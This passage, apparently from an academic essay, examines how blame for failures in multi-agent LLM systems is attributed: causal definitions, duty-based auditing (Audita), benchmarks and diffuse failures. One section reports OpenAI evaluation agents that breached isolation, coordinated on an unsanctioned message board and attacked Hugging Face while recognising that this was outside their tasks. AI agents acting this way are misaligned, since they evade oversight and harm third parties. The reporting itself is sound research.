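The degrees add up to 2 in the "match" run and to 5/3 with the five solvers, so they are not shares of blame. A low degree means that other errors could have produced the failure, not that the agent's mistake was small.

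Degrees can also express uncertainty about what would have happened. In the "match" run, D never asked again, so the log cannot show whether a second request would have brought the right figure. The example assumes that it would. If it would have brought 120 again, correcting B alone would not have saved the run, and the errors would be redundant instead of joint. Chockler and Halpern suggest taking the expected degree over the situations one considers possible. A developer who thinks the two outcomes equally likely would put B's degree at 3/4.

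Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply this theory to AI agents, including those that command robots. Their system first handles pre-emption by discarding messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then grades the remaining messages under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, so two redundant commands get 1/2 each. Du and Chen prove that this procedure agrees with the NESS test on what they call monotone models, roughly those in which one harmful message never undoes the effect of another. The "sum" run would not be monotone if B could return 25.

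### Where the definitions disagree

NESS and Halpern–Pearl do not always agree. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If the lethal amount is 120 kilograms, both companies are causes. If it is 50, the modified definition counts the two companies together as the cause. If it is 80, only the company that dumped 100 kilograms is a cause, although Halpern notes that the law would typically want to count the other as a contributing cause too.

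The "sum" run behaves the same way if the grader accepts approximate answers. B's error adds 10 to the total and C's adds 15. With a tolerance of 20, the total of 125 fails but correcting either error makes the run pass, so the errors are joint. With a tolerance of 5, they are redundant. With a tolerance of 12, correcting C's error makes the run pass but correcting B's does not, so C's error is the only but-for cause and the only cause under the modified definition. Wright's method would also count B's error, because B's 10 is necessary in a set of conditions where C's 15 is described only as "at least 3".

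I find the modified definition more useful to a developer at this tolerance, since correcting B would achieve nothing. But Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) criticizes the many variations on Pearl's work, including Halpern's, for ignoring the NESS idea that Pearl set out to capture. The gap may be smaller than this criticism suggests, because *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a NESS-style definition agrees with an earlier Halpern–Pearl version. These conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

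The disagreements concern which errors count as causes. None of these definitions favours an error for having come earlier in the run.

### Why one label is not enough

The argument against the single-label format has four premises:

1. The format requires exactly one agent and one step for each failed run.
2. The purpose of failure attribution is to identify the errors responsible for the failure.
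3. In some failed runs, several errors are responsible, and they can combine in different ways.
4. One agent and one step cannot represent several errors or the way they combine.

So for some failed runs, every answer the format allows is incomplete, and a better judge could not fix that.

The first premise is true by design, and the fourth can be checked by counting. Suppose that B and C both made a mistake. There are six possibilities: only B's mistake mattered, only C's did, the failure needed both, either was enough, B's pre-empted C's, or C's pre-empted B's. The format has only two labels for these cases, B's step and C's step, so at least three of the six must get the same label. A run of ten steps has ten possible labels and 1,023 non-empty sets of steps.

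For joint causes, the third premise follows from the Who&When definition, which allows several decisive errors in a run. Zhang and colleagues also write that several agents made mistakes in many of their runs, though those mistakes may not all have contributed to the failure. For redundant causes, the premise depends on accepting something like the NESS test or the Halpern–Pearl definition. If only but-for causes count as causes, the "sum" run has none, and the right answer is "no single error", which the format cannot express either.

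The second premise is the easiest to reject. A defender of the format can argue that developers need only a place to start, not a full causal account. This is reasonable, but it changes what the label means. Du and Chen reject naming a single culprit because their readers include insurers and regulators, who need to know who else was responsible. A developer might not care, as long as fixing the labelled error leads to a working system.

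### Is choosing the earliest error harmless?

Choosing the earliest error could then be a harmless convention, like a rule for breaking ties. Wright's *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility* (1987) gives some support to such conventions. It separates three legal questions: whether the conduct was wrongful, whether it contributed to the injury, and whether some principle relieves the defendant of liability anyway. Only the second is causal, and picking "the" cause from several contributing ones always relies on other principles. The earliest-error rule can therefore be non-causal without being wrong, and has to be judged by whether it helps developers repair their systems.

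In the "match" run, correcting either solver is enough to prevent the failure. A developer who corrects B will probably consider the problem solved, but C is still wrong. D now needs a second request every time C repeats its mistake, and the failure returns if B ever makes the same mistake again.

In the "sum" run, correcting B changes the total from 125 to 115, which a benchmark that records only success or failure still counts as a failure. A developer who keeps the correction and diagnoses the new run will find C's error, now the only one, and correcting it brings the total to 100. In this case the convention adds one round of diagnosis. But a developer who keeps only changes that turn a failure into a success will undo the correction to B. Correcting C alone gives 110, so the developer will undo that too, and can alternate between these two valid corrections indefinitely without fixing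 the system.

The "highest" run looks much the same after correcting B, with D reporting 120 instead of 130. It also shows that the cause of a failure and its remedy can differ. B's error caused the wrong report and C's did not, so an auditor could fairly clear C of responsibility for this run. But the developer has to correct both errors, or the system would fail again.

The order of calls can make this problem worse. If the planner had called on C before B, C's 120 would be the first mistake in the run. A judge that picked it would send the developer to fix an answer that D had discarded, and D would still report 130 after the fix.

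One possible objection is that developers test changes over many runs, so a useful correction will show up in the average. Suppose that B and C are each wrong in 20% of runs, independently. Under the "sum" rule, the system fails whenever at least one of them is wrong, which is 36% of runs (assuming their errors never cancel out). Only 4% of runs contain both errors, so eight in nine failures have only one error to label. Completely fixing B reduces the failure rate from 36% to 20%. The earliest-error convention does little damage in this case.

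The result is different if the two solvers tend to be wrong together, for example because both misread the same ambiguous instruction. In the extreme case, they are wrong in exactly the same 20% of runs, and the system fails in those runs. If the developer completely fixes only B or only C, the other solver is still wrong in the same runs, so the failure rate stays at 20% however many runs the developer tests.

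## When failing to intervene is a cause

An agent can also contribute to a failure through an omission, or not taking an action it should have taken. For example, a checker contributes by omission if it never objects to a wrong answer.

Suppose that the system now outputs D's figure automatically unless E objects, and that an objection makes D ask the solvers again. In the "match" run, B and C both return 120, D accepts it, and E does nothing. If E had objected, D would have asked again and got 100, so E's silence passes the but-for test, just as B's and C's errors do. The Who&When formula does not cover this silence, because it replaces a wrong action with a correct one and E took no action. Methods that return only a step number cannot identify E either, since other agents took all four steps in the log.

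Other omissions do leave a step, because the agent acts but skips part of the job. In the Unlambda puzzle, the Orchestrator passed on WebSurfer's incomplete definitions without checking them. *VerifyMAS* (2026) tests a run against a list of error types, which includes separate types for skipped and flawed verification. The TraceElephant rule from Chen and colleagues can assign the failure to a verifier that misses an error, but the label then omits the agent that introduced the error.

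The legal scholar Andrew Simester holds that an omission can cause an outcome, and that one person's failure to prevent the outcome does not relieve another of causal responsibility. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, replies that the first claim needs a fuller defence, because the law could treat omissions as a separate ground of responsibility instead of as causes.

### Which silences count

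Planner A did not object in the "match" run either. If A could see D's figure and an objection from A would also have triggered a second request, A's silence passes the but-for test, as does the silence of anyone else who could have stopped the report. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) calls this the selection problem, the difficulty of explaining why people pick out one omission as the cause from among all the conditions.

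*Causes and Explanations*, in which Halpern and Pearl define actual causation, illustrates the problem with a hospital. A doctor forgets to treat Billy on Monday, and Billy is still sick on Tuesday. In a model that includes only Billy's doctor, the doctor's omission is a cause. But if the hospital has 100 doctors and the model includes a variable for each, the other 99 omissions are causes too. Halpern and Pearl leave out the other doctors because they want to focus on Billy's doctor. That gives the expected answer, but only because the modeller has already decided whose inaction matters. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) accepts that modellers have a lot of leeway in choosing variables, though it argues that others can challenge a bad choice.

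*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that a refined definition can avoid blaming the other doctors even if the model includes them. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes a refinement that ranks possible situations by how normal they are. "Normal" can refer to what usually happens, but also to moral rules, laws, an institution's policies or how a machine should work. It is normal for Billy's own doctor to treat him and unusual for 99 others to do so. Similarly, objecting is part of E's job but not A's.

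*Absence and Abnormality* lists eight papers whose psychological experiments indicate that norms affect which events and absences people consider causes. It also quotes a stronger claim from Henne et al., that absences are causes only if they are abnormal. These experiments cannot settle what an attribution method should return, but people may select causes for a reason that developers share. According to one view in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, people usually name a cause to identify a good place to intervene.

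*Graded Causation and Defaults* answers the objection that causation should not depend on anyone's norms by arguing that the equations linking the variables are still objective. Norms enter only when someone asks, after the event, who or what was responsible, and whoever relies on a norm has to defend it. In a multi-agent system, the developer can write the norm down beforehand as a duty, such as "E must compare every figure with its source before release". Without a declared duty, there is no principled way to count E's silence as a cause but not A's.

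### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen build declared duties into Audita. Every message carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and its intended effect. A separate registry holds each agent's duties. If an agent never sends a message that its duties require, Audita adds a variable for the missing message.

One of their examples is a robot accident. A sensor detects a person entering the robot's area, and the supervisor has a duty to send a halt command within a set time. The supervisor sends nothing, and the robot carries out an earlier motion command and comes too close to the person. The accident required both the motion command and the missing halt, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, but only the supervisor broke a duty.

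Audita analyses an incident in this order:

1. **Filter.** It discards pre-empted and other ineffective messages.
2. **Grade.** It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining messages and to omissions. The degree of responsibility is 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of events in the cause X and |W| is the number that the test holds fixed. If several causes include the same agent, the agent gets the highest degree.
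3. **Replay.** It runs the incident again with X changed and reports a cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a preset margin. For a missing halt, the replay inserts the command that the supervisor's own policy would have produced from the recorded sensor readings.

Replay is exact only if the models, software and random seeds are fixed. When another company hosts the model, Audita repeats the runs and reports a confidence interval.

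The verdict for each agent has four parts, which Du and Chen take from negligence law. Duty is the set of obligations that applied to the agent, and breach is the set it violated. Causation is the agent's degree of responsibility, and harm is the outcome and its severity. An agent is culpable if it both breached a duty and helped cause the outcome.

A breach and a cause do not always occur together. In the "match" run, E's silence is both. In the "sum" run, if B and C repeat their answers when D asks again, an objection from E would not have prevented the failure, so E is in breach but did not cause it. The agent that sent the robot's motion command is a cause but committed no breach.

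Separating breach from causation also protects agents from being framed. Suppose an attacker sends a harmful command only if an innocent agent sends its routine message. The routine message is then a but-for cause of the harm. Du and Chen tested this attack and a related one on 600 incidents. The framed agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 in all of them, but Audita never found the framed agent culpable because it had broken no duty.

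Under this protection, some harmful mistakes count as nobody's breach. Audita's duty rules depend only on an agent's own messages and inputs. One rule, for example, requires a solver's final answer to match its own working. If B misreads the question and then reasons consistently to 50, it breaks no duty. Du and Chen prove that no rule of this type can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong answer that caused a failure. A rule that did both could tell right answers from wrong ones, so it would already have solved the task. An insurer may be content to excuse B, but a developer still needs to know that B's figure was wrong, so the causal part of the verdict matters even when there is no breach.

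### Solvers and an aggregator

Du and Chen first tested Audita on GSM8K, a public set of math word problems. Their pipeline has a planner, three solvers that work in parallel, an aggregator and a verifier, with Qwen2.5-72B as the main model. The aggregator has a duty to combine the solvers' answers by a declared rule. Du and Chen generated three collections of 480 cases, one for development and two held back for testing, and injected faults in proportions based on a taxonomy of multi-agent failures.

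The researchers expected joint causation to be rare when they injected a single fault, but a solver's error and the aggregator's breach were both necessary for 56 of 57 failures in one collection, 43 of 47 in another and 39 of 41 in a third. The paper gives the range as 95–98%, but 43 of 47 is 91.5%, and the pooled rate is 95.2% (138 of 145). None of the failures had the single-culprit structure that the Who&When format assumes.

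The design of the pipeline probably explains much of this. Suppose the declared rule is a majority vote. If one solver is wrong and the other two are right, an aggregator that follows the rule still returns the right answer, so the run can fail only if the aggregator also goes wrong. Du and Chen similarly argue that an aggregator with a duty is a co-cause of nearly every failure that fulfilling the duty would have prevented. The result therefore applies to systems that have a safeguard, and to one small pipeline in particular. A system with a single solver and no checker would have no second breach to find.

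Du and Chen also looked for evidence from other systems in the Who&When dataset from Zhang and colleagues. In 108 of its 184 runs (58.7%), an agent with a checking or orchestrating role stayed silent when the labelled error occurred and was not blamed for it. Only 58 of the runs come from Magentic-One, so at least 50 of these cases must come from teams that CaptainAgent assembled.

This figure counts possible omissions. The roles were identified from the agents' names, and a name like "verifier" does not show what the agent had to check or whether it had a turn to speak. The logs could not be rerun, so nobody knows how many of these runs would have succeeded if an agent had objected.

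The next table compares methods on the GSM8K failures. Each method's score is the distance between the degrees of responsibility it assigns and the true ones, summed over agents, so lower is better. Single-step replay changes one step at a time and reruns the system. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, credits each participant with its average contribution over all the orders in which participants could join.

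| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge, all-at-once | 0.589 |
| Single-step replay | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answer to the problem | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answer | 0.159 |

Without its duty rules, Audita does no better than single-step replay, so the rest of the improvement comes from those rules. But the "true" degrees depend on the same rules. An agent that breaks no duty has no culpability in the ground truth, however wrong its answer. A judge that blames a solver for an honest error therefore loses points, and Audita does not. The comparison shows that Audita applies this standard much more accurately than the alternatives, but it cannot show that the standard is right.

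The same issue explains the surprising last row. Access to the correct answer leads Audita to treat some honest errors as breaches, though the ground truth excuses them. The difference between the two versions is also only 0.011, while the standard deviation across the three collections is about 0.03.

Audita also does not always beat the Shapley value. On Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest model tested, the Shapley value had an error of 0.041, compared with 0.111 for Audita. Audita did better on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, but the Llama test included only 25 scoreable incidents.

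### CulpaBench

The aggregator in the GSM8K pipeline does send a message. To test omissions that leave no message, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark of over 1,000 simulated accidents with planted causal structures in a facility with several robots. Because the simulator is deterministic, they can compute the true degrees by rerunning each accident without particular commands.

Du and Chen based the structures on 42 public reports of robot accidents. Eleven involved a missing safeguard, such as an absent supervisor or a machine that nobody had locked out of operation, and seven more involved a machine that started unexpectedly during maintenance. Together these make up 18 of the 42 reports, so omissions are not rare in industrial accidents. None of the reports involved redundant causes, but Du and Chen included them because the legal literature treats them as a hard case.

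The table shows the responsibility error on 300 accidents for each structure. In the "inert twin" structure, two agents send harmful commands, but a lockout stops one of the commands from having any effect. In a "chain", agents faithfully pass on a bad instruction. The judge column covers the three original Who&When methods.

| Structure | Audita | Audita without duties | Language-model judges | Single-step replay | Shapley value |
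|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant commands | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.500–0.567 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Inert twin | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.000–0.150 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Pre-empted command | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000–0.017 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Omission | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Chain | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The judges did well when one command was responsible and the other had no effect, but badly when the commands were redundant and two agents shared responsibility. The two cases produce identical transcripts, so any method that reads only the transcript must give the same answer to both. Audita can distinguish them because it records whether each command took effect.

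Audita's perfect scores mostly confirm that the program follows its definitions. Checking it against ground truth computed by separate code did expose a fault in the filter, which had been discarding halt commands even in accidents where the timing of a halt caused the harm. But both programs rest on the same theory of responsibility, so comparing them would not reveal a flaw in that theory.

Audita was later tested on an accident structure that had not been used in its development. A robot strikes a maintenance worker because no agent sent the required halt before the worker entered. Every command the agents did send was permitted. In all 74 accidents, Audita blamed only the agent that should have sent the halt, while single-step replay always blamed the robot's controller, the only agent that acted. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs, unless the candidate list included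 the agent that should have sent the halt.

That exception suggests that part of the judges' difficulty with omissions comes from the question they receive rather than their reasoning. A developer could give a judge a list of all agents and their duties without adopting the rest of Audita. Naming one agent is also enough to label this accident. The missing halt has no step number, but a record could give the deadline by which the agent should have sent it.

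### Accidents with no culprit

A method that can blame agents for failing to act also needs to be able to blame no one, or it will mistake accidents for omissions. Du and Chen tested this on 300 simulated accidents caused by events in the environment, with no agent involved. Audita blamed no agent in any of them. The language-model judges blamed an agent in every run, in all three formats, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. These judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, so newer models may do better. The human annotators of Who&When had no "NONE" option.

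Models do not always assign blame. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six agents, in which an auditing model read the agents' reports and had to identify where a fault had entered. In 7,996 runs with no fault and no complaint from any agent, the auditor never assigned blame. When an agent raised a false alarm in a fault-free run, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with one model running the chain and 62.6% with the other.

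The results probably differ because the judges in CulpaBench knew an accident had occurred, whereas Arslan's auditor had no reason to suspect a fault until an agent reported one. Judges in failure attribution always know that a failure occurred, and that knowledge seems to lead to false accusations.

Stricter instructions might help. *AECG* (2026) uses two independent judges to decide whether a skill, a reusable set of instructions for an agent, contributed to a failure. Under its prompt, the judges must abstain if the log is incomplete, they cannot find the first deviation, they cannot choose between several candidates, or something other than a skill explains the failure better. The system records evidence against a skill only if both judges name it and neither abstains. This should reduce false attributions, but it makes abstentions ambiguous. In the "match" run, a judge that could not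 choose between B and C would give the same response as one that found no culprit.

### The choice of duties

Audita's answer also depends on who wrote the duties. Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the duty standard. The degrees of responsibility stayed the same, but the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always state the standard behind it.

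Whether E is to blame could depend on a single line in the registry. If E's duty is to compare each figure with the source, its silence in the "match" run is a breach. If its duty is only to check that the report contains a figure in the right format, E has done its job and its silence is not a variable in the model. A developer who writes the duty after seeing the failure can therefore decide whether E is to blame. Registering duties in advance prevents this, but it does not ensure that the duties are good. If all the agents comply and the system still fails, the registry may need to change, and a verdict about individual agents will not show that.

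The full method also needs logs and replays that many systems do not provide. On the Who&When logs, Du and Chen could use only a reduced version that reads the transcript. It named the labelled agent in 40.8% of runs, compared with 41.3–51.1% for the judges. Each label names only one culprit, so a method gets no credit for also finding a silent checker. The search for causes also takes longer as the number of interacting candidates grows, from about one second for eight to 62 seconds for fourteen.

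Finally, Audita requires an outcome that becomes true at a particular moment, such as a robot coming too close to a person. Du and Chen exclude harms that build up gradually without such a moment.

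## Failures spread over an exchange

A diffuse failure comes from many messages that are each acceptable, and no single step decides it. It can look like a failure with redundant errors, because correcting one message leaves the run failing in both cases. But each redundant error is wrong on its own. In the "sum" run, anyone who knew the right parts could mark B's 50 and C's 75 as wrong without reading the rest of the log. In a diffuse failure, a reviewer could check every message separately and find nothing to correct.

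Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this "diffuse causation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for an Australian government department. They list it as one of three reasons an investigator may fail to find the agent that caused an outcome. The other two are an incomplete record and a complete record in which the decisive step is hard to identify. Under diffuse causation there is no decisive step, because the harm came from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues conclude that investigators can attribute such harm only to the participating agents together.

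They also say that better record-keeping would solve the first two problems. That seems too hopeful for the second, since their definition already assumes a complete record. A better judge might help with the second problem, but only if a decisive step exists. In practice it is hard to tell whether a judge has missed the decisive step or there isn't one, because the judge has the same log in either case.

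### A trip over budget

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Dittany*, describe a small case in which valid results combine into a failure. A user wants a seven-day trip for five people through three cities, with ground transport and family accommodation, for at most $3,000. One agent picks the cities, a second collects accommodation and transport options, and a third assembles the itinerary, combining lodging at $2,880 with transport at $720. Both records are valid and each cost is below $3,000, but the total is $3,600.

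Changing one record could repair this failure, so it is not fully diffuse. If the transport stays the same, lodging for $2,280 or less would meet the budget. The lodging record therefore passes the but-for test if cheaper lodging exists, even though the record contains no mistake. None of the options already collected met both the budget and the family requirement, so the repair needed more research.

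A judge could instead blame the third agent for accepting the total, the step where the breach became visible. But that agent had no suitable lodging to choose and could only have asked for more options.

The same run also contained an ordinary error, a truncated first response from the second agent, which a retry fixed. The single-label format can easily record that error, but correcting it did not help the budget.

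Dittany is a repair framework that starts from the unmet requirement. It checks each result separately, then in combination, and leaves a requirement such as the total budget pending until all the relevant results are available. Across 9,000 runs on 30 applications, task accuracy was 84.76% with Dittany and 58.01% without it. These figures cover every kind of failure, so they do not show how many failures came from valid results that conflicted with each other.

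### What MAST attributes to misalignment

The best-known count of multi-agent failures gives only indirect evidence of how common failures spread over an exchange are. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes grouped into system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. A language model applied the taxonomy to 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. Its labels agreed with those of human experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

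The misalignment group has six modes:

| Mode | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action does not match its reasoning | 13.2% |
| The agents drift away from the task | 7.40% |
| An agent does not ask for clarification | 6.80% |
| The conversation restarts unexpectedly | 2.20% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.90% |
| An agent withholds information | 0.85% |
| Total | 32.35% |

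Most of these modes point to a particular step, so the total does not measure the share of diffuse failures. The largest, a mismatch between reasoning and action, happens within one agent's turn. Without it, the total falls to 19.15%.

Of the categories in MAST, drifting away from the task is closest to a diffuse failure, but a single bad message can also start a drift. Some diffuse failures may also fall under other categories, such as a missing final check. The category alone does not show whether one correction would have prevented the failure.

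A later classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), allows several labels per run because failures can involve several interacting causes. Using several labels helps with joint and redundant errors, but it helps less when no message warrants a label.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports two cases that come closer, both involving agents that estimated probabilities for prediction-market questions. In one, the agents criticised each other's estimates and dropped a correct minority view under pressure to agree. In the other, agents seeking a consensus anchored on a midpoint. The first case fits MAST's communication modes, but the second matches no single mode cleanly.

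Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the underlying tendency conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Moving a little towards another agent's estimate is often sensible, so a reviewer might accept each such message, but it becomes a problem when every agent does it.

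### Twenty small increases

Suppose solvers B and C take turns revising a cost estimate. It starts at 100, the correct figure, and the grader accepts anything up to 115. Each of twenty messages raises the estimate by 1, perhaps to round up a price or allow for a small risk. A reviewer would accept any one of these increases. The final estimate is 120, so the run fails.

If undoing one increase does not affect the others, undoing one leaves the estimate at 119 and undoing four leaves it at 116, which is still too high. Undoing any five brings it to 115, and the run succeeds. There are 15,504 ways to choose five messages from twenty. Each is a minimal repair set, meaning a set of corrections that restores success but would not if any one were left out.

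The rules and tests from earlier sections give the following answers. The Who&When rows treat each increase as a mistake. Strictly speaking, no message in this run is a mistake, so the Who&When formula has nothing to test.

| Rule or test | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who&When formula, every later step correct | Message 1 |
| Who&When formula, same agents run on | None |
| TraceElephant | Message 16 |
| DCFA | All twenty messages tie |
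| NESS | All twenty messages contributed |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Each set of five messages is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/5 for each message |
| Shapley value | 1/20 for each message |

Message 16 raises the estimate to 116. If no later message can lower it, failure is then inevitable, so the TraceElephant rule picks message 16. But that message added the same amount as each of the other nineteen, and the rule picks it only because fifteen others came before it.

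The definition that Wang and colleagues use for DCFA cannot choose a step, because every correction brings the estimate closer by exactly 1.

Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values avoid an arbitrary choice of one message. The outcome depends on a given message only after four others have changed, so its degree of responsibility is 1/5. Shapley values are calculated by adding the messages one at a time in every possible order. The sixteenth message added always turns success into failure, and each message is sixteenth in 1/20 of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/20. The Shapley values add up to 1, and the degrees of responsibility add up to 4.

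Both answers are correct, but neither helps a developer much. Every message gets the same number, so the result doesn't show where to start. The numbers would also be the same whether the agents raised the estimate out of caution, out of deference to each other, or because they were instructed to round up, and each of these causes needs a different fix.

The 15,504 repair sets also apply to only one run, because the next run will contain different messages. Undoing messages 2, 5, 9, 14 and 17 would rescue this run without changing how B and C behave. Finding a repair set can take many replays. A search that tried each message alone, then every pair, and so on would replay the run 6,195 times without success before it reached the sets of five. The habit of raising the estimate on every turn might recur in later runs, which is a reason to look for patterns across messages, as some newer methods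 do.

Grouping the messages by agent gives a more useful answer in this case. If B and C sent ten messages each, undoing all of the messages from either agent leaves 110, and the run succeeds. Each agent's messages taken together are therefore a but-for cause, although no single message is, and a developer could repair the system by changing either agent's instructions. The single-label format cannot express this because it requires a step as well as an agent.

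The result depends on how the designer divided the work. With four agents sending five messages each, undoing any one agent's messages brings the estimate to 115, just enough for that agent to pass the but-for test. With twenty agents sending one message each, no agent passes.

### Dividing an outcome among 1.7 million users

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the idea of shares to a much larger population. It uses data from 1,671,587 real accounts on the social network Bluesky, covering fourteen days in April 2026, to test methods meant for simulated societies of language-model agents. The outcomes are properties of the whole population, such as the "heat" of a topic, which combines users' average follower reach, posting activity and replies received.

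The usual way to compute Shapley values requires many reruns with different groups of participants, which is impractical at this scale. The study uses the Aumann–Shapley method instead. It raises every user's features together from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how much each user's own features move the outcome along the way. The resulting shares satisfy four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole change in the outcome.
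- **Symmetry:** users who contribute identically get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a user who has no effect gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if the outcome is the sum of two others, a user's share is the sum of the shares in those two.

When one technology topic's heat was attributed to users, the 1% with the most followers received 3.7%, the next 9% received 19.9%, and the remaining 90% received 76.4%. An average user in the top group received more than four times as much as an average user in the bottom group, whose large share came from its size.

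The individual shares are nearly meaningless, since an average user in the bottom group accounts for about one two-millionth of the outcome. The group shares are informative because the groups differ. The twenty messages can't be compared this way unless someone knows how to sort them into groups.

In a panel of 100 users drawn from the most visible 5%, the top two groups received 48% of the attribution, compared with 24% in the full population. A judge that reads only the most prominent messages in a long log may make the same kind of error.

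The paper states that a large share is not a claim of counterfactual causation, so the 76.4% does not mean that the topic would have stayed quiet without those users. The shares also depend on the outcome chosen. For the same topic, the top 1% received 3.7% when the outcome was heat and 9.7% when it was the variance between users. The method also requires an outcome that changes smoothly, so anyone who applied it to failed runs would have to replace success or failure with a score. If the score for the twenty-message run were the final estimate, each message would again get 1/20 of the increase.

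### One label for the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

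A label naming one agent and one step would be a poor summary of this failure. One candidate for the label is the agent that set up the main message board, but agents had already set up another board about five hours earlier, so they might have found each other anyway.

Another candidate is the most prominent early coordinator, which sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% at first and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

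The participants are even harder to rank. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. With so many involved, removing any one of them would probably have changed little.

The incident looks more like redundancy on a very large scale, with some coordination, than a clean case of diffuse failure. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as outside their assigned tasks, so many of their messages were unacceptable by themselves. The investigators could not settle the question by replay because they had no way to query the main model involved. It is unknown whether the attack would have happened without the coordinator.

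A single label could still record a narrow fact, such as which agent posted first on the main board, but not that hundreds of agents joined or that the coordinating role passed between them.

### Is the designer's choice the decisive error?

A defender of the single label could accept all these examples and look for the decisive error outside the run. The error could be that someone let B and C revise an estimate twenty times without comparing it with the original, or built a travel planner whose accommodation search had no spending limit. In the Hugging Face case, many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and the isolation between them did not hold.

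When no message is wrong, the design is the natural thing to repair. A rule that flags any estimate more than 15 above its starting point would have caught all twenty increases at once. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives a general reason for such checks. Accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checking the components cannot replace checking the system.

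In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations assign responsibility for failures to roles, system owners or approvers in advance. Somebody is then accountable even if an investigation finds no decisive actor.

This reply doesn't save the format, though, because the label can only name an agent in the run and a numbered step, and the designer and the design choice are neither. The reply also applies too widely. Some design change would have prevented almost any failure, including an ordinary one such as Assistant's miscount of the films, described in the first section, which a second counter might have caught. If that makes the designer's choice decisive, the answer is the same for nearly every failed run, and the developer learns nothing about this one.

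Usually, more than one design choice could have prevented the failure. In the estimate system, it would have been enough for the designer to limit the number of revisions, tell the agents not to round up, or add a final check against the original figure. Picking one of these missing safeguards as the cause raises the same selection problem as picking one silent agent. Different people may also be responsible for different choices. In the Hugging Face case, the benchmark's developers were responsible for the impossible tasks and OpenAI for the isolation, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

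Design changes don't always fix the problem, either. Cemri and colleagues tried two and raised success by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, but failures remained. A change can also cause failures in other runs. A strict cap of 115 would have prevented the failure in the twenty-message run, but it would reject the right answer whenever costs really had risen to 120.

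## When experts disagree about which step failed

Experts who read the same log often blame different steps, although the examples so far assume that reviewers agree on which actions were mistakes. The failure may have had several causes, or the experts may have different standards for a correct run. These two situations are easy to confuse because both produce several plausible labels for one failure.

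In the "match" run, every reviewer who knows the right figure would mark both solvers' answers as wrong, so they would agree that the run has two causes. Suppose planner A never told the solvers to cite a source. One reviewer counts this as a mistake, because looking up a source would probably have led B and C to 100. Another thinks the plan was fine and blames only the solvers. They may agree that a better plan would have prevented the failure but disagree about whether A was wrong not to write one.

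Replay can show which corrections would have saved a run, but not whether A's plan was a mistake. The Who&When formula can't settle that either, because it tests only actions that someone has already judged to be mistakes. A developer can resolve the disagreement only by choosing a standard for what counts as a mistake, for example by writing down A's duties.

Reviewers may also disagree because one of them overlooked an error or because the log lacks information they need. More careful reading or a fuller log would resolve these disagreements.

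### How Who&When reached its labels

Zhang and colleagues divided the 184 logs equally among their three experts, so at first only one expert labelled each log. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed these until all three were persuaded, instead of taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any discrepancies until they agreed.

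Discussion is a good way to catch oversights, but if two experts expected different things of a planner, the final label shows only which view prevailed. The dataset also can't show how often the experts would have disagreed, because they did not all label every run independently.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One runs and doubted the labels of 14. They found three sources of uncertainty, which sometimes overlapped:

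- In nine runs, the agents made several attempts at the task, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error.
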